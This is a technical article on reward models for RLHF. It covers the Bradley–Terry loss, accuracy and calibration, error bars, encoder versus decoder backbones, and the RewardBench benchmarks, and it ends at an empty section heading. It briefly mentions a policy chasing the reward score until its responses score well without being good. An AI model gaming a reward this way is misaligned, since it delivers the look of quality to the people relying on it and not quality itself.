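# Accuracy of reward models trained on preference pairs: encoder and decoder backbones, and what accuracy measures

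## What a reward model learns from preference pairs and how its accuracy is counted

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one numerical score for the response. Developers train it on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Training aims to give the chosen response the higher score. Developers usually report the model's quality as accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it scores the chosen response higher.

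Developers build a reward model from a pretrained language model, called the backbone, which is usually an encoder or a decoder. In an encoder, such as BERT, every token (a word or a piece of one) attends to all the others, and during pretraining the model usually learns to fill in masked words. In a decoder, such as GPT, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, and the model learns to predict the next token.

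### What reward models are for

The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they sample responses from the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The language model that writes the responses is called the policy. The classic algorithm for adjusting it is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which raises the reward in small, limited steps.

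OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied this recipe to GPT-3, with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. The reward in that work was not the bare score. OpenAI's researchers subtracted a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, because a policy that chases the score without restraint can end up with responses that score well and are not good. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives the same idea in a compact form:

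$$r_{\text{total}} = r - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{initial policy})$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $D_{\text{KL}}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Anthropic's researchers used $\lambda = 0.001$ and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

RLHF is now one of several methods developers use after pretraining. Lambert lists it alongside supervised fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. Reward models are used mainly for tasks without such a check.

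A reward model can also improve responses without changing the policy's weights. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Anthropic's researchers collected part of their preference data this way, mostly with N = 16. Developers can also run the procedure on many prompts and use the top-ranked responses as training data. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, describes this filtering as a common way to build a high-quality dataset and gives Meta's Llama models as examples.

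### One pair, from prompt to training step

One of OpenAI's example prompts asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home. Suppose the policy writes two such stories, and a labeller reads both and picks one. That choice is the only label the reward model learns from for this pair.

Projects differ in how they gather the picks. OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt at once, and a ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so one sitting produced between 6 and 36 of them. Anthropic's crowdworkers talked to a model and chose between two replies at every turn. They also recorded how strongly they preferred the reply they chose. The researchers dropped the pairs with the weakest preferences and then ignored the strength of the rest, so a story that won by a hair and a story that won easily went into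 training with the same label. (Two people often disagree about which story is better, too, so some labels would come out the other way with a different labeller.)

To train the model, the developer joins the prompt to the chosen story and runs the text through the backbone. A small added layer turns the backbone's internal representation of the text into a score, in a way that differs somewhat between encoders and decoders. The same weights then score the rejected story, with the same prompt in front of it. The model computes each score without using the other response, which is called separate scoring. If the chosen story scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the difference of 0.8 is the margin. A loss function converts the margin into a penalty, and the optimiser adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it.

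Developers typically train for only one pass over the dataset because, as Lambert notes, more passes tend to cause overfitting. OpenAI's researchers saw overfitting within a single pass when they shuffled all their pairs, because one response can appear in as many as eight pairs. They fixed it by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch, which also saved computation because the model has to score each response only once.

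### The Bradley–Terry loss

The standard loss comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking things by paired comparison. Their model gives every item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ to

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

A neural network produces scores that can be negative, so the usual move is to write each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the score. For a chosen response with score $r_c$ and a rejected one with score $r_r$, dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_c}$ gives

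$$P(c \succ r) = \frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c} + e^{r_r}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}} = \sigma(r_c - r_r),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Put the other way round, the margin is the log-odds that people prefer the chosen response.

The loss then follows from maximum likelihood, that is, from looking for the weights under which the labels in the dataset would have been most probable. If the labels are independent, the probability of seeing all of them is the product of the individual probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without moving its maximum, and changing the sign turns the maximum into a minimum. With $d_k$ for the margin on pair $k$ and $n$ pairs in all, the quantity to minimise is

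$$L = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log \sigma(d_k).$$

Some papers write the term for one pair as $\log(1 + e^{-d})$. It is the same thing.

For the two bear stories, the margin of 0.8 gives a preference probability of $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$ and a loss of $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$. Had the labeller picked the other story, the margin would have been −0.8, the probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is the predicted probability minus one. Its magnitude is 0.31 for the original label, which widens the gap between the two scores, and 0.69 for the reversed label, which narrows it. Training on a pair therefore changes the model a lot when the label contradicts its scores, whether the model or the label is wrong, and very little when the model already agrees confidently with the label.

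If many labellers compare the same two stories and 69% pick the first, the loss averaged over their labels is lowest when the margin is $\log(0.69/0.31)$, which is 0.8 again. So with enough labels per pair, the loss would push the margin towards the actual split of opinion. Real datasets don't have that many labels per pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a typical response appears in a single comparison, whereas Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots that uses the same mathematics, had over 26,000 comparisons per chatbot. A reward model has to estimate the split from similar pairs elsewhere in the data.

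Sun and colleagues also state what the formula assumes about annotators. It assumes that every response has a fixed true value, that each annotator adds a personal bias to each value and picks the response with the higher total, and that the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. A Gaussian distribution would instead give Thurstone's older model, and the choice between the two depends on fit and mathematical convenience. Other assumptions are easier to doubt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several common complaints: the formula doesn't allow ties, it assumes preferences are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C), and it reduces helpfulness, safety and everything else to one number.

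### Why one score has no meaning by itself

Add 100 to the scores of both bear stories. They become 101.2 and 100.4, the margin is still 0.8, and the probability and the loss are what they were before. The same holds for any constant:

$$(r_c + a) - (r_r + a) = r_c - r_r.$$

The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because each pair in the usual kind of dataset compares two responses to the same prompt. The loss does not set the scores for the bear story relative to those for a question about tax law. A score of 1.2 is therefore informative only when compared with the score of another response to the same prompt.

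*Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) gives the example of a very good response to one request that scores 1 and a mediocre response to another that scores 100. This is an extreme case. A real network's scores are probably more comparable across requests, since the same weights produce all of them, but the training data don't guarantee this. Practitioners set the arbitrary offset by convention. OpenAI's researchers, for example, shifted their scores so that responses written by labellers averaged zero before they began reinforcement learning.

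How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. Best-of-N compares responses to a single prompt, so adding a constant to all their scores doesn't change which one it picks. Filtering a dataset by keeping every response that scores above 2, however, may select prompts as much as responses. Sun and colleagues suggest letting annotators compare responses to different prompts, which would put scores for different prompts on a common scale. They find no inherent advantage in restricting each pair to one prompt.

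### Pairwise accuracy and its best-of-four variant

Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs with a positive margin:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of test pairs with } r_c > r_r}{\text{number of test pairs}}.$$

Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The test pairs may be in-distribution, meaning they come from the same dataset as the training pairs and were labeled the same way, or they may come from a separate benchmark. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the first widely used benchmark of this kind, counts a win whenever the chosen response outscores the rejected one and reports the percentage of wins.

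RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, uses a harder version. Most of its prompts have four responses, one correct and three incorrect, and the model gets the point only if it scores the correct one highest. Guessing gives 25%. This accuracy is not interchangeable with accuracy on pairs. If a model would score the correct response above any given incorrect one 90% of the time, its best-of-four accuracy can be anywhere from 70%, if the failures never fall on the same prompt, to 90%, if they always do. So a lower number on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench is partly due to the scoring method, though RewardBench 2 also uses harder material.

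A benchmark's main score is often an average of the accuracies on its parts. The main RewardBench score combines the accuracies of several sections, so a pair in a small section counts more than a pair in a large one. RewardBench 2 gives its six domains equal weight.

### Margin size and calibration

Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin. The table shows what five margins mean under the Bradley–Terry model and how accuracy counts them.

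| Margin | Probability that people prefer the chosen response | Loss | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | 0.12 | 2.13 | wrong |
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | wrong |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.64 | right |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | right |
| 4.0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | right |

Accuracy gives a correct prediction the same credit whether the model is barely confident or almost certain, so two models with the same accuracy can have quite different margins. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed this in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* with 60 reward models built on DeBERTa-v3-base, an encoder. They trained some models on plain labels and others on slightly softened ones, where the target probability for the chosen response was a little below 1. With the Bradley–Terry loss, each of the three softened versions had an accuracy, averaged over three training runs, within 0.1 percentage points of the plain model's.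 Their margins were 82% to 90% of the plain model's.

In the same experiments, Lin and colleagues split their test pairs in half by how confidently a simpler auxiliary model favoured the chosen response. The plain Bradley–Terry models got about 90% of the clearer half right and 57% of the less clear half, or roughly 74% overall. A test set with a different share of close pairs would have given the same models a different overall accuracy.

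A reward model is well calibrated if the probabilities implied by its score margins match how often people prefer the higher-scoring response. For example, among pairs where the scores imply a probability of about 0.69 for the higher-scoring response, people should prefer that response 69% of the time. If they prefer it only 60% of the time, the model is overconfident. Anthropic's researchers checked their models by plotting accuracy against score difference. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed the theoretical curve closely, while models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. The match did not hold everywhere, because accuracy fell when both responses had high scores, and reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward such responses.

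*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) uses preference probabilities from openly available reward models, after correcting them for possible overconfidence. The correction sorts the predictions into bins and replaces each one with the share of pairs in its bin in which the first response actually won.

A simpler correction is temperature scaling, which divides every margin by one positive number $T$, the temperature, so that the probability becomes $\sigma(d/T)$. With $T = 2$, the bear stories' margin of 0.8 becomes 0.4 and the probability drops from 0.69 to 0.60. Developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on pairs set aside for this purpose. Dividing by a positive number never changes a margin's sign, so accuracy stays the same. For this reason, *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026), a study of small models that choose among fixed options, reports calibration error alongside accuracy.

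Temperature also helps interpret the result about shrunken margins. After Lin and colleagues fitted a separate temperature to each model, the four Bradley–Terry versions had average losses between 0.513 and 0.515 (always answering 0.5 would give 0.693). Most of the difference between them was therefore a difference of scale, which was removed by dividing each model's margins by its temperature.

The scale of the scores does not matter for best-of-N, because halving all N scores leaves the same response with the highest score. It does matter for PPO with a penalty, where halving every score has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$ and keeps the policy closer to where it started. This is why it seems too strong, in this case, for Sun and colleagues to argue that a reward model needs only to get the order right because its purpose is to identify good responses. Developers can retune $\lambda$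 to compensate for a uniform change of scale, but not for margins that are too large on some kinds of prompt and too small on others, and accuracy cannot reveal either problem.

### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the pairs that somebody might have collected, and another sample would have given a somewhat different accuracy. Papers seldom say how different. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, complains that the field has mostly treated evaluation scores as exact measurements and left out the error bars. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the arithmetic. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent items, the standard error is

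$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side covers the true value about 95% of the time.

The four main sections of RewardBench hold 2,985 pairs. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 0.55 points and the 95% confidence interval is about 1 point either way. The headline score weights the four sections equally, which widens the interval to about 1.2 points either way. The mathematics domain of RewardBench 2 has only 183 items, so at 70% accuracy the standard error is 3.4 points and the interval runs from about 63% to 77%. A reward model that scores 74% in that domain may well be no better than one that scores 70%.

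A comparison between two models can be more precise than this if both were scored on the same items. Miller recommends computing the difference item by item, because models tend to get the same questions wrong and subtracting cancels out the shared difficulty. Suppose two models score around 90% on the 2,985 pairs. If their results are treated as independent, the scores must differ by about 1.5 points for the gap to be distinguishable from noise. If their item-by-item results have a correlation of 0.5, about 1.1 points is enough. This method requires each model's result on every pair, which a leaderboard of averages does not include.

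The formula can also understate the standard error, because it assumes independent items and items often come in groups. Miller found that accounting for the groups made the standard error 1.9 times as large on a mathematics test with the same questions in several languages, and 3 times as large on a reading test with many questions about each passage. Preference data are grouped in this way whenever one prompt supplies several pairs, as in OpenAI's rankings. The test set of Lin and colleagues had 22,561 pairs from 12,554 prompts, and they computed their uncertainty by resampling prompts.

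*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual standard error formula because the normal approximation behind it fails on small benchmarks. The objection is right in principle, but it changes little for the 183 mathematics items, where the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, runs from 63% to 76%. It matters much more for tiny subsets and for accuracies near 100%. For example, one subset of RewardBench has 28 pairs. If a model orders all of them correctly, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 88% to 100%.

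None of these intervals accounts for randomness in training. Lin and colleagues trained the same Bradley–Terry model three times, changing only the random seed, and got 74.3%, 74.9% and 74.6% on the same test pairs. If two backbones are each trained only once, a half-point gap between them could easily come from the seeds.

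## How encoders and decoders turn a response into a score

Suppose a user asks "Capital of Australia?" and the policy answers "Sydney, sorry, Canberra." To keep the example small, we count each word as one token and ignore punctuation, which a real tokenizer would include. A BERT-style encoder adds a classification token at the front, and a decoder reward model usually has an end-of-sequence token at the back, so either backbone processes seven tokens.

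### The attention mask

Each backbone turns the tokens into vectors and passes them through a stack of layers. In every layer, attention mixes information between positions. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced the T5 models, describes this step as a weighted average:

$$y_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the incoming vector at position $j$, $y_i$ is the outgoing vector at position $i$, and the model computes the weights $w_{ij}$ from the incoming vectors. The attention mask determines which weights are fixed at zero. An encoder's mask fixes none of them, while a decoder's causal mask sets $w_{ij}$ to zero whenever $j > i$, so no information flows from later tokens to earlier ones.

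| Token | Attends to, in an encoder | Attends to, in a decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | all seven tokens | itself |
| Australia | all seven tokens | the prompt |
| Sydney | all seven tokens | the prompt and itself |
| sorry | all seven tokens | the prompt, "Sydney" and itself |
| Canberra | all seven tokens | all six words |
| Extra token (first in the encoder, last in the decoder) | all seven tokens | all seven tokens |

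The encoder's vector for "Sydney" can reflect that the policy later retracted the answer. In the decoder, only the vectors for later tokens can reflect this, because the vector for "Sydney" doesn't depend on the text after it.

Full attention takes a lot of computation on long texts, so newer encoders use it in only some layers. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ModernBERT, an encoder with full attention in every third layer. In the other layers, a token attends only to others within a window of 128 tokens, so the opening and ending of a 1,000-token response can exchange information directly only in the full-attention layers.

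### From vectors to one number

The last layer produces one vector per token, and the model has to reduce these to a single vector before it can compute a score. This step is known as pooling. Encoders usually take the vector of the classification token or the average over all tokens. Decoders take the vector of the last token. A linear layer then multiplies each number in the pooled vector by a learned weight and adds up the products. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, write the decoder version as

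$$r(x, y) = \mathbf{h}_{[x,y]} \mathbf{W}_r,$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\mathbf{h}_{[x,y]}$ the vector of $d$ numbers at the end token, and $\mathbf{W}_r$ a column of $d$ weights. With $d = 3$, a vector of (0.5, −1, 2) and weights of (0.4, 0.2, 0.6) give a score of 0.2 − 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.2. Real vectors are longer. The smaller ModernBERT model has 768 numbers per vector, so a linear layer of this kind adds 768 weights to a backbone of 149 million.

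The pretrained backbone comes with an output head that scores every token in the vocabulary. Developers usually replace that head with the single-output layer, as *SparseRM* (2025) describes. The new layer typically starts with random weights. Some projects extend it, such as the encoder model in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), which adds terms for structured features of the text to the weighted sum over the pooled vector.

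A decoder's score is best read from the last token, because only that token attends to the whole response. Under a causal mask the first token attends only to itself, so its vector would be identical for every response and every margin would be zero. Averaging the vectors of all the tokens works better than using the first, but it includes vectors computed before most of the response had appeared. In *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks*, Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) compared pooling methods using Google's Gemma 2 decoders on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. With the causal mask, the 2-billion-parameter model averaged 88.6 with the last token and 84.5 with the mean, and the 9-billion-parameter model averaged 90.4 and 87.5. A learned weighted average fell in between at both sizes. Without the mask, the choice of pooling changed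 the average by at most 1.2 points. GLUE does not test preferences, but the reason for the last token's advantage applies to any text.

Encoders have a milder version of the problem. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes how ModernBERT can pool its output by either using the classification token or averaging over the tokens. It notes that, in the windowed layers, the classification token does not attend to every token of a long text. Averaging may be safer for such texts.

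When software batches texts for a decoder, it fills the shorter ones with padding tokens. If the padding goes on the right, the last position in most rows is padding, so the code has to find the last real token and read the score there.

The linear layer could also produce a number at every earlier token of a decoder, but the standard loss doesn't train those numbers. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, measured the accuracy of these numbers in seven reward models. Halfway through the responses, the models ordered between 48% and 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 84% to 94% at the last token. Nikulkov then added loss terms that pull the earlier outputs towards the final score, and the largest model's midpoint accuracy rose from 60.1% to 88.9%. So half a response often contains enough to predict which one people preferred, but an ordinary reward model isn't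 trained to make that prediction early, and its running scores are a poor guide to where a response went wrong.

### Encoder-decoder models

T5 has an encoder that processes the input with full attention and a decoder that produces the output one token at a time under a causal mask. The decoder also has an additional attention step, cross-attention, which lets each output position use the encoder's vectors.

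In a T5 reward model, the encoder processes the prompt and response, and the decoder does little more than produce the score. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the decoder only scoring tokens and trained the resulting score with the Bradley–Terry loss. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, trained T5 to output "Good" for chosen summaries and "Bad" for rejected ones, and used the probability of "Good" as the score. These labels don't record which summary each one was compared with, so a summary that beats one rival and loses to another gets both labels. The Bradley–Terry loss can fit both comparisons by giving that summary a score between those of its two rivals.

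By its masking, T5 belongs with the encoders, because every token of the response can attend to the whole exchange. A prefix language model can do the same with a single stack. It uses full attention over the input and a causal mask over the output, so it works as an encoder when the whole exchange is treated as input.

### What pretraining may leave in the vectors

BERT learned during pretraining to fill in masked words and to predict whether one sentence follows another, as Hugging Face notes. BERT masked 15% of tokens. Warner and colleagues raised the rate to 30% for ModernBERT and dropped the sentence prediction task, which had brought no improvement. *DeBERTaV3* (2021) introduced the encoder family that Lin and colleagues used. It replaces masked-word prediction with replaced-token detection, in which a smaller network fills the masked positions with plausible words and the main model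 labels each token as original or replaced. T5 learned to write out missing spans of text.

None of these tasks trains the pooled vector to represent quality, so fine-tuning has to teach the model to summarise the response there. In a decoder, the end-of-sequence token comes when there is nothing left to predict about the response. ModernBERT dropped sentence prediction, the only task dedicated to the classification token. We can only guess how each task affects a model's strengths and weaknesses. Masked-word prediction should produce vectors that capture how well a word fits the text on both sides. Replaced-token detection is closer to spotting errors, and a model trained on it might detect that "Sydney" is out of place as the capital of Australia. Next-token prediction should encourage a decoder to produce vectors that summarise everything so far, including topic, tone and perhaps accuracy,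 because all of these affect how a text continues.

### What else changes with the backbone

Comparing a published encoder with a published decoder rarely isolates the effect of the attention mask. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) note in *Seq vs Seq* that decoders are generally larger and trained for much longer, because most research has gone into them. BERT was trained on roughly 137 billion tokens. ModernBERT was trained on 2 trillion, but its larger version still has only 395 million parameters. The decoder reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) range from 600 million to 8 billion parameters.

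Many decoders have also been fine-tuned on conversations before reward modelling begins. Nikulkov's reward models, for example, started from instruction-tuned checkpoints. Encoders are seldom fine-tuned this way. Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, suspects that this is why the TinyRM models, which use ModernBERT, did worst on chat. Training them on conversations did help.

Context length limits how much of a response the model can score. Older encoders accept 512 tokens. If the prompt takes up 450 of them, about 60 remain for the response, and the rest is cut off. If the prompt alone fills the input, the chosen and rejected texts become identical, the margin is zero and the pair counts as wrong. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) describes rejecting the text encoder of CLIP, an image-and-text model, because it could not hold the longer responses in the preference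 data. ModernBERT accepts 8,192 tokens, which removes most of the problem for ordinary chat. Skywork-Reward-V2 used a limit of 16,000.

Encoders and decoders also differ in their tokenizers. Most newer encoders still use BERT's, which discards line breaks and indentation. A reward model with that tokenizer cannot distinguish correctly indented Python from the same code with wrong indentation, or a list from a paragraph with the same words. Warner and colleagues gave ModernBERT a newer tokenizer that handles code better. A decoder from the same family as the policy usually shares its tokenizer, so responses don't have to be converted back to text and tokenized again.

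### The cost of a score

As a rule of thumb, one pass through a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. A 500-token exchange therefore takes about 0.4 trillion operations with the larger ModernBERT and 8 trillion with an 8-billion-parameter decoder. This 20-fold difference comes from the models' sizes, since an encoder and a decoder with the same number of parameters need about the same number of operations.

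Claims about fast encoders often conflate decoders that score a response with decoders that generate text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives times of 10 to 70 milliseconds for specialised decision models and 0.5 to 5 seconds for large language models. The slower figure is for models that generate an answer token by token, so it is relevant to generative reward models, which write a critique of the response. A decoder with a score head makes one pass and generates no text, so most of the gap disappears.

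The mask does have some effect on the amount of computation. According to the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), full attention computes a weight for every pair of positions, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of weights. A causal mask needs only about half of them. It also lets a decoder process the prompt once and reuse the resulting vectors, because they do not depend on the response. With a 1,000-token prompt and 16 responses of 200 tokens, a decoder that stores those vectors processes 4,200 tokens, while an encoder must reprocess the prompt for each response and processes 19,200. This can offset part of a small encoder's advantage in best-of-N.

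A T5 model with $L$ encoder layers and $L$ decoder layers has about as many parameters as a decoder-only model with $2L$ layers, but takes about as much compute to run as one with $L$ layers, because the encoder and decoder each process only their own part of the text. When T5 is used only for scoring, nearly all of the text goes through the encoder.

How much this matters depends on how the reward model is used. Pan distinguishes the compute a reward model uses during policy training, which ends when the policy is finished, from the recurring compute needed to filter data or choose among responses for users. Even during training, the reward model takes up memory because PPO typically keeps it loaded alongside the policy. Zhao and colleagues point out that this limits how large a policy fits on the same hardware.

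### Three ways to fine-tune an encoder on pairs

Suppose an annotator prefers plain "Canberra" to "Sydney, sorry, Canberra". Pan tried three ways of teaching ModernBERT from pairs like this.

The conventional method is a pooled classification head, which scores each response from the classification token or the average vector.

Pan's second method labels every token of the chosen response 1 and every token of the rejected response 0. The idea comes from process reward models, which grade the steps of a solution, and it gives the model many more training signals per pair. But nobody has judged the individual tokens, so the word "Canberra" is labeled 1 in the chosen response and 0 in the rejected one, and the encoder can tell the two apart only by the surrounding text.

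The third method is a fill-in-the-blank prompt. The input contains an instruction, both responses under the labels "Choice 0" and "Choice 1", and a closing sentence that states which choice is better, with a mask token in place of the number. The model predicts the masked token, and training raises the probability of the correct digit. The method needs no new head because the pretraining head already predicts masked tokens. *It's All in The [MASK]* (Clavié, Cooper and Warner, 2025) had shown that ModernBERT can answer general questions in this format after training on 20 million examples with one-token answers. Older encoders, and a newer one with less varied pretraining data, did noticeably worse, so how well the method works may depend on the backbone.

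Pan found the third method much better than the other two. But the comparison changes both the output head and whether the input contains both responses, so it does not show which change helped. A pooled head could also work on an input with both responses, but Pan left separate tests of the components to future work.

### Separate and joint scoring

The fill-in-the-blank prompt is a form of joint scoring. Another is PairRanker, which Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) introduced in *LLM-Blender* to choose among answers from 11 language models. Its input contains the prompt and two candidates, each preceded by a marker token. A small network combines the prompt's marker vector with each candidate's to produce two scores, and the candidate with the higher score wins. Jiang and colleagues argue that good answers often differ only subtly and that even people find it hard to judge one without the other.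 Zhao and colleagues trained T5 to score answers jointly and separately, and found joint scoring about two points more accurate.

Joint scoring introduces an order effect. Position is part of the input, so swapping the candidates can change the verdict, as *PairReranker* (2022) also notes of a near-identical ranker. In a decoder the two places are not even equivalent, since the second response attends to the first but not the reverse. Shuffling the order during training reduces the effect without guaranteeing consistency. To guarantee it, the developer can run both orders and combine them. If $s(a,b)$ is the model's confidence that $a$ is better when $a$ comes first, then

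$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[s(a,b) - s(b,a)\right]$$

changes sign, and nothing else, when $a$ and $b$ trade places. Suppose $s(a,b) = 0.9$ and $s(b,a) = 0.3$. Each run favours whichever response comes first, but the combination is 0.3 in favour of $a$. The price is twice as many passes.

A model that compares responses jointly can also produce cyclic preferences, which are impossible with separate scores because those place all the responses on a single scale. If people's own preferences are cyclic, a joint model could represent them, but it would not then identify a best response.

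With separate scoring, choosing among N candidates takes N passes. With joint scoring, the number depends on how many pairs the developer compares.

| Method | Passes for N candidates | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scoring | $N$ | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Joint, knockout, one order | $N-1$ | 3 | 15 | 63 |
| Joint, knockout, both orders | $2(N-1)$ | 6 | 30 | 126 |
| Joint, every pair, one order | $N(N-1)/2$ | 6 | 120 | 2,016 |
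| Joint, every pair, both orders | $N(N-1)$ | 12 | 240 | 4,032 |

Zhao and colleagues used a knockout tournament. Jiang and colleagues offer a single pass through the list that keeps the current winner, but they got their best results from comparing every pair in both orders. One compromise, from *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (2023), is a sorting algorithm that ranks the whole list in a number of comparisons proportional to $N \log N$. Another, from Liusie and Fathullah's *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024), is to combine the results of a subset of comparisons statistically. With many candidates, they needed as few as 2% of the pairs to match the full set.

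Each joint pass is also longer because it includes two responses. With a 200-token prompt, sixteen 300-token responses and no reuse of earlier computation, scoring each response separately processes 8,000 tokens. A knockout tournament with each match run in one order processes 12,000 tokens, and comparing every pair in both orders processes 192,000.

PPO needs a reward for each response, but a joint model only compares two responses. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained the policy directly on winner-and-loser pairs instead of using PPO. For each document, they sampled eight summaries and ran the tournament, which produced seven pairs.

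### Why either architecture might score better

The argument for encoders is that causal masking prevents a token's vector in a decoder from depending on later tokens, which the T5 paper calls a frequently cited drawback. Judging a response often means rereading its beginning in the light of its end, as with "Sydney, sorry". A decoder can partly make up for this because its last token attends to the whole text and has many layers in which to combine the information, but its earlier vectors still can't take the ending into account. How much this matters is an empirical question, and it probably matters less in deep models. ModernBERT, though an encoder, also has windowed layers in which each token attends only to nearby tokens.

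Decoders may make better reward models because their pretraining is larger and reward modelling reuses it directly, with the same attention mask and often the same conversational format. Checking a factual answer takes stored knowledge, such as that Canberra is Australia's capital, and models with more parameters and more training text generally have more of it. Clavié and colleagues grant that decoders are often better at logical reasoning, but attribute this partly to step-by-step written reasoning, which a model that outputs only a score does not do. They also cite evidence that fine-tuned encoders can match language models 100 times their size at text classification. It is unclear whether this carries over to preferences, since sorting texts by topic or sentiment takes less knowledge than checking an answer.

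If the mask matters most, an encoder should outperform a decoder of the same size pretrained on the same data. If scale and reuse matter most, matching size and data should shrink or eliminate the decoder's lead. Weller and colleagues built the Ettin models for such comparisons. Each encoder is paired with a decoder that shares its data, layers and size and differs only in mask and pretraining objective.

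## Scores of published encoder and decoder reward models

Most published scores for encoder and decoder reward models come from systems that different people trained in different years on different data, though matched models like Ettin are an exception. These systems do share a benchmark, usually RewardBench or RewardBench 2, both from the Allen Institute for AI.

### RewardBench

RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four sections. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, assembled most of them from existing test sets and checked them by hand.

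| Section | Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A clearly better answer, often from a stronger model | A clearly worse answer |
| Chat Hard | 456 | An answer that follows the instruction | Mostly a well-written answer to a slightly different instruction |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal of a harmful request (490 pairs) or an answer to a harmless one that sounds harmful (250) | The reverse |
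| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code (984 pairs) or a human's solution to a mathematics problem (447) | Code with a bug, or a model's wrong solution |

Because the sections have equal weight, one Chat pair counts about four times as much as one Reasoning pair. Within Reasoning, mathematics and code have equal weight. The original paper also included a fifth section of older preference datasets at half weight. Later comparisons usually leave this section out, which makes only a small difference for most models but explains some of the mismatches between published figures.

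Lambert and colleagues selected pairs in which the chosen response is about as long as the rejected one or shorter, so a model can't raise its score by favouring long answers. But a model that always prefers a refusal gets 66% in Safety, and one that prefers human-written solutions can score higher on the mathematics pairs. A section score well below 50% means that the model systematically prefers the wrong response.

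### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains, five of which use the best-of-four format.

| Domain | Prompts | Correct response | Incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate | Contain factual errors, often subtle |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | Break the constraint |
| Math | 183 | Right answer | Wrong answers |
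| Safety | 450 | Refuses | Comply |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question | Answer a slightly different question |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several valid answers | Invalid answers |

The Ties domain has its own scoring. One of its prompts asks for a colour of the rainbow and has seven correct answers. The model gets credit if every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, and further credit if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Guessing scores well below 25% in this domain.

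About 70% of the prompts in Malik and colleagues' benchmark come from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, whereas RewardBench reused prompts from existing evaluations. Models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on RewardBench.

### OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model and its contemporaries

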